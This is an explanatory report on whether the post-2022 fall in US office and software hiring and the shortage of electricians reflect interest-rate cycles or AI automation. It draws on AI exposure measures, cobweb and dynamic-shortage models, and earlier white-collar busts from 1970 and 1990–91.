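# White-collar busts, skilled-trades booms and AI: is the shift in labour demand a cycle or automation?

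## What would a cycle look like, and what would automation look like?

Since 2022, employers in the United States have hired fewer software developers and other office workers, while many have struggled to find electricians. An index of software vacancies on the job site Indeed stood at 72 on 1 May 2026, compared with 100 in February 2020, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service (FRED, *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, 2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has said that a shortage of electrical workers is the main problem slowing the company's data-centre expansion in the country, Fortune (2026) reported. *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Google. Both companies need many electricians and would benefit if more people trained for the trade,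 so their claims need other evidence. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, provides some. It found that vacancies mentioning data centres more than doubled in two years, and that about a quarter of them were for installation and maintenance workers.

The white-collar bust and the skilled-trades boom may or may not share a cause. High interest rates could have slowed office hiring while an unrelated building boom kept electricians busy. Or AI could have caused both, since it does some office work and runs in data centres that electricians have to wire.

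White-collar work here means office and professional work done mainly with information, such as software, finance, marketing and administration. The skilled trades are manual occupations that people learn through apprenticeship or vocational training, such as electrician, plumber, welder and heating technician. A change in demand for either group is cyclical if it reverses once its cause passes, such as high interest rates or a spending boom. It is structural if employers still want a different mix of labour after the economy recovers. For example, a bank that stops hiring analysts because its clients have stopped borrowing will want analysts again when lending picks up, but a bank that stops because software now drafts the analysts' reports may not.

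Displacement is the loss of work or job openings because a technology now does tasks that people used to do. It can happen through layoffs, which make the news, or through reduced hiring, where nobody loses a job but new graduates find fewer openings.

### How researchers measure exposure to AI

Nobody can directly observe how many jobs AI has taken, so most studies start from AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. The most widely used measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). It uses the task lists in O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each judged whether a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) would at least halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality. They labelled the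 task E0 if it would not, E1 if the model alone would, and E2 if the saving would require extra software built on top of the model.

An occupation's usual score, which Eloundou and colleagues call beta, is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2. Tasks that O\*NET lists as core to the job count double. The example below scores a bookkeeping clerk, using illustrative tasks and labels that are not from the study.

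| Task | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Write reminders to customers who owe money | 2 | E1 |
| Enter invoices into the accounts | 2 | E2 |
| Match bank statements against the ledger | 2 | E2 |
| Settle disputes with suppliers by phone | 2 | E0 |
| Draft a monthly summary for the owner | 1 | E1 |
| Take cash and cheques to the bank | 1 | E0 |

The weights add up to 10, with E1 tasks making up 3/10 of the job and E2 tasks 4/10. Beta is therefore 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5, so the clerk's work is half exposed. The estimate ranges from 0.3 if only E1 tasks count to 0.7 if E2 tasks count in full. An electrician who spends the day pulling cable and fitting panels would score close to zero, since perhaps the only exposed task is writing the customer's quote.

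If clerks score 0.5, a firm might have one clerk do the work of two, or keep both and chase more debts, so the score does not mean that half of all clerks will lose their jobs. Eloundou and colleagues stated that exposure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of the tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with more than half exposed.

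The scores also depend on which model assigns them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication that applied the same rules using three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix thinking with physical work, as many skilled trades do. This may matter less for most employment studies, which only rank occupations and split them into fifths, because a ranking can stay much the same even when the average changes a lot. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which follows millions of American workers through payroll records, reports similar results with five other exposure measures. But *AI Exposure Scores* also cites a comparison of a decade of such measures in which single scores correlated weakly with one another, and some ran in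 opposite directions.

An occupation's exposure to AI also doesn't show how much its workers use it. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, points out in *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use.

### What the labour-market figures count

Employment is the number of people in work at a given moment. It rises with hires and falls with separations, which include quits and retirements as well as layoffs. Job postings are advertised vacancies. They usually show that employers want to hire months before employment changes, but an advertisement costs little and may not lead to a hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

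These measures can conflict in the same month. In November 2026 American employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The jobs figure comes from a survey of employers. The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households and leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work.

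Employment figures by age, taken alone, can make a general hiring freeze look like a shift away from young workers. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, which hires nobody for a year and lays nobody off. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size, because as many workers age into it as age out of it.

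Average wages can also go up without anyone getting a pay rise. A team of three senior staff on $150,000 and two juniors on $75,000 has average pay of $120,000. If the juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises to $150,000. The kind of pay a study counts matters too. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use include base pay but not bonuses, shares or overtime. That omission could hide much of a boom in the trades, because Hsu (2026), in *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, reports lots of overtime.

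### Six tests

If the fall in office hiring is cyclical, the data should look different from what automation would produce in at least six respects.

| Test | A cycle predicts | Automation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| When did the fall begin? | With the interest-rate rises of spring 2022 | After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, perhaps well after |
| Does it reverse when rates fall? | Yes, with a delay | No, or only for workers whom AI makes more useful |
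| Which occupations suffer most? | Those most sensitive to interest rates | Those most exposed to AI |
| Which age groups lose? | The young, in most occupations | The young, mainly in exposed occupations |
| What happens to wages? | Pay growth slows widely | Pay may fall or rise, depending on the tasks AI takes |
| Does output grow while employment does not? | No, both weaken | Yes |

Timing helps separate the effects of interest rates from those of AI. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising rates in March 2022 and added more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). ChatGPT appeared eight months after the first rise. Researchers writing in ProMarket used a similar gap in Sweden, where the central bank raised rates in April 2022. A fall in vacancies that month would point to interest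 rates, while a fall only after November, concentrated in exposed jobs, would point to AI. In the United States, Iscenko and Curto Millet date the peak in vacancies for the most exposed fifth of occupations to March and April 2022. They are economists at Google, which sells AI, but the dates are hard to dispute. However, the dates only show how the fall started. When researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) allowed for changes in each firm's total employment, the relative decline among young workers in the most exposed jobs became notable only in 2024. Interest rates may therefore have started the fall, and AI may have contributed later.

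A cyclical fall should also reverse. Hiring in early 2022 was unusually strong, so a return to the pre-pandemic level would be enough to count as a recovery. But total vacancies can recover even if openings for beginners don't. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software vacancies rose between May 2025 and May 2026, but senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase.

Two problems undermine the comparison between occupations, which ought to be the cleanest of the six because construction is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI. If rates were the only cause, builders should have suffered at least as much as programmers. But data-centre orders have supported construction in these same years, so busy electricians do not show that high rates are harmless. Researchers also disagree about which office jobs are sensitive to rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard information, finance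 and professional services as among the sectors most sensitive to the cost of capital, and note that these sectors employ about 38 percent of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, against under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead use estimates of how each occupation responded to past rate changes, and find that occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to rates. They concede that those estimates predate 2020 and rely heavily on goods industries, so they may fit the office jobs of 2022 poorly.

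Young people lose out in every downturn because they depend on new openings, so a fall in their employment could be cyclical. Automation could hurt them for a more particular reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge taught in textbooks and courses more easily than knowledge gained through years of practice. Evidence for automation would be a larger loss among the young in exposed occupations than in others, while older workers in the exposed occupations hold steady. Even that could arise if exposed occupations froze hiring hardest for some other reason. During a freeze, the youngest group shrinks as its members grow older and are not replaced, a problem that data on postings by seniority avoid. In the data that Iscenko and Curto Millet examined, which end in August 2025, junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. More recent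 figures from Indeed Hiring Lab, which cover all occupations, show senior postings up 13.5 percent since January 2025 and entry-level postings down 6.3 percent.

Wages are the weakest test, since automation can push them either way. If AI takes over a bookkeeping clerk's invoice entry but not the disputes with suppliers, the job needs more skill, so firms may employ fewer clerks and pay each of them more. If AI takes over the difficult part instead, more people can do what remains, and pay will tend to fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this reasoning from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. They add that wages may be slow to adjust, in which case flat pay is weak evidence about either hypothesis.

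Rising output with flat employment may be a sign of automation, but a firm that hired too many people in 2021 and then let numbers drift down would show the same pattern, because the surplus staff were adding little. A lack of measured productivity growth would not rule out an effect from AI either. *What is really happening to jobs?*, by researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent, but gives several reasons why such gains may not show in national figures yet. The tasks that AI speeds up may be a small part of the economy, other steps in the work can cause delays, and firms that reorganise around a new technology often become less productive at first.

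### Two hypotheses that can both be true

No single test can show whether the shift is a cycle or automation, partly because occupations more exposed to AI also differ from others in many other ways. Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as other differences between occupations, any of which might explain why some have done worse. Demand could therefore fall most in the most exposed occupations for reasons that have little to do with AI. The tests are more useful in combination. A decline would be hard to attribute to a cycle if it began after 2022, was larger in more exposed jobs within the same firm, continued after interest rates fell and came with rising output.

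Both hypotheses can be true. A firm might freeze hiring in 2022 because borrowing had become expensive, discover by 2024 that its remaining staff could cover the gap with AI, and never reopen the posts. The Stanford institute's researchers lean towards a similar sequence, in which other factors plausibly drove the decline around 2022 and a direct effect of AI is more plausible by 2024. It is then more useful to ask how much of the fall each cause explains, and in which years. The trades need a separate answer, because a spending boom can end whether or not office jobs come back.

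Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and so do the measurement tools. O\*NET describes American jobs, so researchers elsewhere have to translate its categories into their own. Lund and colleagues cite a Danish study of AI chatbots at work, which could include only occupations whose American and international classifications matched cleanly.

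## Why do occupations swing between shortage and glut?

Demand for an occupation can change within months, but training takes years. The number of qualified engineers or electricians today therefore reflects choices people made under different conditions, and a shortage can turn into a glut without any change in technology. Employers add to the problem by raising pay slowly when they are short of staff. Construction is also unstable because builders work mostly on additions to the stock of buildings, and the additions can shrink while the stock is still growing.

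Anyone who attributes the current bust in office hiring to AI has to show that it differs from what these delays would produce on their own. The delays also affect the trades, where a shortage can look permanent until shortly before it ends.

### The cobweb model

The oldest account of such swings comes from farming. When pigs sell at a high price, farmers breed more of them, and the extra pigs all reach market together a year or so later. The price collapses, farmers cut back, and pigs become scarce again. Three economists, in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States, worked out the theory independently in 1930, according to *Cobweb Theory Market Stability and Price Expectations*. It is called the cobweb model because a graph of successive prices and quantities winds around the point where supply meets demand, like a spider's web. Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, distinguished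 between swings that stay the same size, swings that grow and swings that die away.

In the labour-market version, students take the place of the farmers. They choose a field by today's pay but graduate years later. Two equations are enough to describe what happens. In both, zero means the normal level before anything changed. The first equation gives the number of extra people, E, who enter the occupation in year t:

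E(t) = β × W(t − L)

W is pay, L is the length of training in years, and β is the number of extra entrants that each extra point of pay attracts. The second equation gives pay in year t:

W(t) = D(t) − γ × E(t)

D is the pay rise that demand would cause if no extra entrants arrived, and γ is how far each extra entrant pulls pay down. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

W(t) = D(t) − βγ × W(t − L)

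Suppose that demand rises and stays at its new level. Pay can then settle only at D ÷ (1 + βγ), the level that attracts just enough entrants to keep pay there. The gap between actual pay and that level is always minus βγ times the gap L years earlier, so pay alternates between too high and too low. The gap shrinks each time if βγ is less than 1 and grows if βγ is more than 1.

Suppose a degree takes four years, βγ is 0.8 and a lasting rise in demand is worth 10 points of pay. Pay first rises by the full 10 points because no extra students have graduated yet. Four years later, the students attracted by that pay graduate and bring it down by 8 points, to 2 points above where it started. Few extra students enrol at that level, so after another four years pay is back up to 8.4. It then falls to 3.3, rises to 7.4 and eventually settles near 5.6. Each swing is four-fifths the size of the one before,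 so the swings take about 12 years to halve.

| Years after demand rises | Pay above normal if βγ = 0.8 | Pay above normal if βγ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| 12 | 3.3 | −4.9 |
| 16 | 7.4 | 15.9 |

In the right-hand column, students respond so strongly that the first large graduating class pushes pay below its level before demand rose, and each later swing is bigger. In real occupations the swings can't keep growing for long, because universities run out of places when pay is high and run out of applicants when it is low.

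The example also assumes that new graduates alone determine pay, but in most occupations they are a small part of the workforce. Suppose that enrolment rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in pay, and that pay falls by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in the number of workers. If experienced staff could not do graduates' jobs, graduates' pay would depend only on the number of graduates, βγ would be 3, and each swing would be larger than the last. If experienced staff can do those jobs and graduates are 4 percent of the workforce, a graduating class that is 3 percent larger adds only 0.12 percent to the workforce, so βγ falls to 0.12.

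The effects of several large classes in a row can still add up. Pay stays high until the first class graduates, and by then three more may have enrolled. Together, the four classes would have an effect of 0.48. Most occupations probably lie between the two extremes, because experienced staff compete with new graduates for only some jobs. Starting salaries should therefore swing more than mid-career pay.

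### What Freeman found

Richard Freeman, an American labour economist, applied the cobweb model to graduate professions in the 1970s. *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975) covered physicists, *Legal "Cobwebs"* (1975) covered lawyers, and *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) covered engineers. Engineering suits the model especially well because the degree takes four to five years and leads straight to a job.

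In Freeman's equations for engineers, first-year enrolment rises with engineers' starting pay and falls with pay in other professions. Starting pay falls when more engineers graduate, and rises with spending on research and development and with the output of durable goods such as machinery. A large graduating class therefore reduces the next intake. Syverson's master's thesis, *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (1988), reports that an early version of the equations explained about nine-tenths of the variation between 1948 and 1967.

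Syverson also re-estimated the model. The early version did much worse with reconstructed data, perhaps because the figures from the 1940s and early 1950s were poor, but the 1976 version gave nearly the same results as Freeman's. With data up to 1984, it predicted 1985 enrolment almost exactly and underpredicted 1986 enrolment by about 3 percent. These predictions are a better test than the close fit to earlier decades, because Syverson used data from those decades to estimate the equations, but they cover only two years.

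Changes in demand, many of them decided in Washington, seem to have set off the swings, and students' delayed response seems to have made them larger. Syverson also found that adding the total number of college freshmen to the model barely improved it, so the size of the student population was not the main influence. Research and development spending, about half of it federal, accounted on its own for 94 percent of the variation in engineers' starting pay up to 1972, although spending and pay both rose for most of that period, which makes a close fit easier to get.

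Economists measure how strongly students respond to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in supply for each 1 percent change in pay. Freeman's *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor* (1982) reviews estimates for several professions, including law, physics and engineering in the United States and teaching in Britain. A 1 percent change in pay typically changed one year's supply by less than 1 percent. If the new pay lasted, the eventual elasticity was 3 to 4 according to the body of the review, and 2 to 3 according to its abstract. Both ranges are higher than the 1 to 2 that Freeman gives for college enrolment as a whole, presumably because a single field can also draw students away from other fields.

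Surveys of several thousand students also found that they knew which fields paid best and how salaries had recently changed. Older specialists seldom go back to study a new field, though, so the total supply of workers responds far less than the supply of new ones. Freeman concluded that the swings in engineering were "stable and dampened", which means that βγ is below 1 and that only a large shock makes supply badly overshoot. His estimates therefore describe an occupation that takes many years to settle after demand changes, rather than a self-sustaining cycle.

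### Do students ignore the future?

The cobweb model assumes that students keep making the same mistake, but anyone who noticed the pattern could enrol when pay was low and graduate into a shortage. If enough people did so, the pattern would disappear.

Pashigian (1976), in *The Market for Lawyers*, objected to Freeman's account of the legal profession because repeated forecasting errors would mean that students regularly passed up a bargain in legal education. Law graduates can also move into business when legal pay is poor, which limits any glut. Pashigian thought law schools' slow response was more important. Accreditation rules restricted new schools, and existing ones had little incentive to expand if the university took the extra income. According to Syverson, Pashigian concluded that the supply of lawyers adjusted too slowly to produce cobweb swings.

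Little (1989), in *The Market for Lawyers in British Columbia*, tested both models on data for 1951 to 1983 and preferred Freeman's cobweb model. The number of lawyers adjusted with a lag of about four years, and Little saw no need to restrict entry to the profession. But the choice rested partly on the poor results for Pashigian's model, whose estimates contradicted the theory behind it, and the evidence on lawyers is too thin to decide between the two.

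For engineers, the main challenge comes from Ryoo and Rosen's *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004). They found that enrolment is "remarkably sensitive to career prospects", and that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fits the American data reasonably well. An earlier version of their work, described in the National Academies' workshop report *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, combined wage and employment data from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, with figures from the Engineering Manpower Commission and the National Science Foundation.

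That version had four equations. Pay depends on the number of engineers and the demand for them. The number of entrants depends on expected lifetime earnings in engineering, the attractions of other professions and the previous year's intake. The number of engineers is last year's number, minus those who leave, plus the entrants. The last equation defines expected lifetime earnings as future pay, discounted because money later is worth less than money now.

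Ryoo and Rosen tested whether students base their expectations on current pay alone, which would produce a cobweb cycle of shortage and glut, or on past pay, future pay, or both. Forward-looking expectations fit the data best. Students also seemed to avoid engineering when many others were already enrolled, as they would if they were considering how much competition they would face at graduation.

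Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that students know the rise in demand will last and can work out how many others will enrol. They expect pay to settle at 5.6 points above normal, because that level attracts just enough students to keep it there. That many enrol from the start, so pay falls from 10 points above normal to 5.6 when the first class graduates, and stays there. The shortage still lasts four years because nobody can train faster, but no glut follows.

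A glut can still happen if students don't foresee a change in demand. If demand unexpectedly returns to normal just before that first class graduates, pay falls to 4.4 points below normal because the extra graduates are now surplus. It would have fallen by 8 points if students had followed current pay. When students look ahead, a shock to demand causes a single painful adjustment, so Ryoo and Rosen's objection greatly weakens the idea that a glut automatically causes the next shortage. The delay and the strong response to pay still hold.

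Participants at the National Academies workshop questioned how well students, or anyone else, could foresee a turning point, which often shows up in the data only years later. They also noted that the model left out immigration as a separate source of engineers, and that forecasting is harder for doctoral students because they train for longer. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about future conditions than students and employers do.

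### Shortages that last while pay rises

Training delays are only part of the reason for shortages. In the 1950s many Americans feared that the country had too few scientists and engineers, and after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik some doubted that a free market could produce as many as a planned economy. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in what sense a shortage could exist, since in a textbook market pay should rise until employers can fill their posts.

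Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, attributed shortages to the time pay takes to rise. A firm has to notice that it cannot recruit, decide to offer more, and wait for people to respond. If demand is still growing, pay keeps lagging behind the level needed to fill the vacancies. They called this a dynamic shortage and regarded it as a normal part of adjustment.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics. For a single occupation, let X be the number of unfilled posts. Employers raise pay by k percent a year for each unfilled post, and each 1 percent on pay closes the gap by m posts, by attracting workers and discouraging some hiring. If growing demand adds e posts a year, the yearly change in the shortage is:

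Change in X = e − (m × k × X)

The shortage therefore grows until it reaches e ÷ (m × k), and stays there for as long as demand keeps growing at the same rate. Suppose demand for electricians in a city grows by 60 posts a year, each 1 percent rise in pay cuts the shortage by 20 posts, and employers raise pay by 1 percent a year for every 50 posts they cannot fill. The city ends up with 150 unfilled posts and pay rising by 3 percent a year. Pay stays 7.5 percent below the level that would clear the shortage.

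If employers reacted twice as fast, only 75 posts would be unfilled, but pay would still rise by 3 percent a year. In Arrow's model, the eventual rate of pay growth depends on supply and demand, and how fast employers react affects only the size of the shortage.

The shortage would end even if demand only stopped growing, with the 150 unfilled posts halving in under two years as pay caught up. Arrow also showed that pay rises can spread to related occupations where demand has not grown, because workers leave those occupations for the better-paid one. For example, higher pay for electricians who install factory equipment could raise the pay of those who wire houses.

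In a dynamic shortage, pay should rise faster than in comparable jobs, so an employer's complaint about recruitment is weak evidence by itself. Kuehn and Salzman, in a history of the engineering labour market, note that Arrow, Capron and other economists of the period found little sign of a classic shortage in wages, employment or graduations. Later figures also cast doubt on claims of a chronic lack of engineers. ASEE Prism's *Boom or Bubble* cites a 2011 Georgetown University study which found that the pay of engineers and engineering technicians rose by 18 percent over 30 years, while that of managers and professionals rose by 54 percent. The Georgetown researchers point out that engineers' pay started from an unusually high level. Such long averages can also hide short booms. Microsoft's and Google's complaints about a lack of electricians would likewise be more persuasive if electricians'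 pay were rising faster than that of similar workers.

### Why builders lose work when growth slows

Employers want electricians because their customers want buildings. Economists call this derived demand, and it applies to office work too. Freeman points out that demand for educated workers depends partly on demand for what they help make.

Derived demand becomes much more volatile when the product lasts for years. People buy bread every day, so steady sales give bakers steady work. A building lasts for decades, and steady use of it creates almost no further work for the people who built it. Demand for construction therefore depends on growth in the capacity customers want. Economists call this effect the accelerator.

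The example below uses illustrative figures for a region that is expanding its data centres. Each unit of new capacity takes ten electricians a year to install, and every two units in use need one electrician for upkeep.

| Year | Capacity at year's end | Capacity added | Electricians installing | Electricians on upkeep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 100 | 55 | 155 |
| 2 | 130 | 20 | 200 | 65 | 265 |
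| 3 | 160 | 30 | 300 | 80 | 380 |
| 4 | 180 | 20 | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| 5 | 190 | 10 | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| 6 | 190 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 95 |

Data-centre capacity never falls. In year 4 it grows by 12.5 percent, but installation work drops by a third because the region added more capacity the year before. By year 6 the region has more data centres than ever but needs a quarter as many electricians as it did at the peak.

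Upkeep limits the fall, as the upkeep column shows. An occupation that mostly maintains what already exists has steadier work than one that mostly installs new things, and many trades do both. If the boom lasts long enough, upkeep can replace some of the lost installation work, although in the example it replaces very little. Electricians can also move to other kinds of construction, if those are not shrinking at the same time.

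Software has a milder version of the same problem. Some developers build new products and others maintain existing systems. When a fast-growing company decides to expand more slowly, it needs fewer of the first group, even if its customers and revenue are still growing. Developer hiring can therefore fall while sales rise, even at a company that has automated nothing and never hired too many people.

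The accelerator and the training delay can reinforce each other. In the example, trainees who started in year 1, while demand was climbing, would qualify around year 5, when total demand was half its peak. An employer who planned training from year 3's total demand would do even worse, because those trainees would qualify after installation work had stopped.

### Which occupations fit which model?

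Training for a skilled trade can take as long as a degree. An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually lasts four or five years, about the same as an engineering degree. Lawyers take longer because law school adds three years to a first degree. But many welders can learn enough for a first job in under a year.

Unlike students, apprentices work while they learn, so a larger intake slightly relieves a shortage from the first year. They also need an employer to take them on. A student can start an engineering degree during a slump, but a contractor with no work has little reason to hire an apprentice. Training places in the trades can therefore disappear in a bust even if plenty of young people want them, and the resulting shortage of electricians becomes noticeable years later, when building recovers. The cobweb has the same delay in the trades as in engineering, but employers'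 decisions contribute to it as well as applicants'.

The cobweb model should fit best where training is long and specialised and employers have no good substitute for trained workers. Kuehn and Salzman give these reasons for cobweb cycles in engineering, and say that most labour markets do not have them. The cycles are weaker when other workers can do some of the work or when trained workers can move to other fields. According to the National Academies workshop report, employers short of engineers may give some engineering tasks to technicians, and physicists who could not find jobs in physics went into finance. A separate National Academies publication reports that since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, the number of engineers has been able to adjust within a year, which makes cycles faster and changes in pay smaller.

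This pattern fits software development less well than engineering, because people also enter software from other degrees or teach themselves, and companies recruit abroad. The delay still affects those who take the usual route of a computer science degree. A student who began a four-year course in autumn 2021, when software companies were hiring heavily, graduated in 2025 into a much weaker market.

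But a glut of graduates is different from a fall in demand. If the main change were a larger supply of developers, more people would work in software, at lower pay, and each vacancy would attract more applicants. Employers would fill posts faster, which might reduce the number of advertisements open at any moment, but they would have no reason to want fewer developers. The cobweb model can therefore help explain why recent graduates have struggled, but most of the fall in software vacancies since 2022 probably has a cause on the demand side, such as interest rates or AI. The model explains even less about clerical work, where training is short and a shortage or glut of trained people should not last long.

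Arrow and Capron's dynamic shortage and the accelerator explain the market for electricians better than the cobweb alone. Much of the demand for electricians comes from construction, the work often requires a licence, and new electricians take years to qualify. A temporary rise in demand can therefore cause a severe shortage and push up pay for several years. Welders are just as exposed to a construction slowdown, but they train faster, so a shortage of welders should end sooner.

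## What happened in earlier white-collar busts?

American office and professional workers had been through at least three large busts before the present one: the aerospace and defence cuts around 1970, the "white-collar recession" of 1990 to 1991, and the dot-com crash of 2000. All three came before generative AI, so they show how far demand for educated workers can fall without it and how long a recovery takes.

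### Aerospace and defence around 1970

In the 1960s, technical careers looked very safe. Hall (1971) reports in *The Market for Professional and Technical Workers* that employment in this group, which includes teachers and health workers as well as engineers, grew by 53 percent over the decade, compared with 21 percent for all workers. The group's unemployment rate then rose from less than 1 percent in April 1968 to 3.4 percent in March 1971, the highest since the series began in 1958.

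Much of the trouble started with federal spending cuts. The annual rate of new defence contracts fell from a peak of $42.3 billion in 1968 to $34.4 billion by June 1970, Time reported, and the government was also cutting its spending on space and research. Boeing, which dominated Seattle's economy, had also overestimated demand for its new jumbo jet, the 747, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Starting in 1970, it went 17 months without a new order from an American airline, and in March 1971 the Senate refused further money for its supersonic airliner, as Sharon Boswell recounts in the Seattle Times.

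Boeing's workforce fell 58 percent, from a peak of 148,672 in 1968 to no more than 62,400 in 1971, according to company figures compiled by Dumovich and Reese in *Boeing Statistics*. Post Alley's *It Won’t Be Your Grandfather’s Boeing Bust* (2020) reports that the cuts removed about 60,000 jobs in the two counties around Seattle, a tenth of all employment there. Accounts of the city's peak unemployment rate range from almost 14 percent, in KUOW's *What can Seattle's Boeing Bust teach us about tech layoffs*, to 17 percent, in The Seattle Times.

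Official unemployment figures for engineers nationwide look much milder, at 0.7 percent in 1967 and 2.9 percent in 1971. *Engineering Unemployment*, an article in the magazine Science for the People, reprints them. The radical scientists who published the magazine thought the survey behind these figures missed many people. Another of its articles, *Unemployment of Scientists and Engineers*, quotes a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who put the rate at 6 percent.

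The official figures give some reason to think the magazine had a point. Between 1969 and 1971 the number of employed engineers fell by 57,000, although universities were producing more than 40,000 new ones a year. Yet an unemployment rate of 2.9 percent meant that only about 34,000 engineers were out of work, about 24,000 more than in 1969. Most of the missing engineers must therefore have retired, left the profession or never entered it. Hall expected that "some aeronautical engineers will take jobs selling mutual funds." An unemployment rate can badly understate a bust in a profession whose members have other options.

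Hall also estimated how much of the slump was due to an ordinary recession. In the recession of 1960 to 1961, unemployment among professional and technical workers had stayed at about 0.31 times the national rate. The national rate in early 1971 was 5.9 percent, so the same ratio would have put 1.8 percent of them, or 208,000 people, out of work, but the actual number was 362,000. By this estimate, the recession explained 57 percent of their unemployment, and the other 154,000 were out of work for reasons specific to their occupations. The split is rough because the ratio comes from a single earlier recession.

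Two of those reasons were the federal cuts and a large supply of new graduates. Total demand for professional and technical workers levelled off at around 11 million jobs, while the number of people wanting those jobs rose by about 500,000 in a year. Employment of health workers still rose from 1.69 million to 1.81 million during 1970, as one would expect if the cause was cuts to particular budgets rather than a general fall in demand for educated workers.

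People largely understood the causes then. Time magazine blamed a weak economy and cuts to defence, space and basic research, and that diagnosis has held up well.

Students reacted strongly. LeBold and Sheridan, in *Trends in Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Granted*, give the yearly figures:

| Year | First-year engineering students | Engineering bachelor's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 77,551 | 36,186 |
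| 1970 | 71,661 | 42,966 |
| 1973 | 51,925 | 43,429 |
| 1976 | 82,250 | 37,970 |
| 1980 | 110,149 | 58,117 |

Enrolment fell by a third in six years, then passed its old level within another three years. The number of degrees awarded reached its low in 1976, when first-year classes were already full again. This delay between enrolment and graduation is central to the cobweb model. The mix of students also changed during the recovery. LeBold and Sheridan attribute about half of the later growth to women, under-represented minorities and foreign students.

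In 1971 Hall predicted that high unemployment among professionals was unlikely to last. That was broadly right for engineers, who were in demand again by the late 1970s. Seattle began to recover in about 1974, and RAND researchers found its economy surprisingly resilient, mainly because well-paid residents could live off their savings. Boeing took far longer to recover. It had 109,098 employees at the start of 1980 and did not come close to its 1968 peak until 1989. Engineers willing to move or change industry could be back at work years before their old employer was hiring at its former scale.

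### The "white-collar recession" of 1990 to 1991

The next bust began with a general recession in 1990 rather than a slump in one industry. Large companies went on cutting staff for years after the recession ended. As late as January 1996, the telephone company AT&T announced that it would cut 40,000 jobs from its managerial workforce. Many Americans concluded that managers and other office workers had lost the security that used to set them apart from factory workers. They blamed competition and the corporate fashion for "downsizing".

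The labour economist Henry Farber tested this belief in *The Changing Face of Job Loss in the United States, 1981-1995* (1997). He used the Displaced Workers Survey, which asks a large sample of Americans whether they have lost a job because a plant closed, work was slack, or the employer abolished the position. These losses may or may not involve technology. The table below gives the percentage of workers in each group who lost a job for one of these reasons within three years.

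| Occupation | 1981–83 | 1987–89 | 1989–91 | 1991–93 | 1993–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8.2 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| Professional and technical | 5.1 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Sales and administration | 8.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Craft workers, operatives and labourers | 21.2 | 11.1 | 17.3 | 13.7 | 13.5 |

Manual workers still fared much worse, losing jobs in 1989 to 1991 at nearly twice the rate of managers and more than three times the rate of professionals. But the gap between manual workers and managers had narrowed. Manual workers were 2.6 times as likely as managers to lose a job in the deep recession of the early 1980s, and 1.4 times as likely in 1991 to 1993. Most of the narrowing came from fewer job losses among manual workers.

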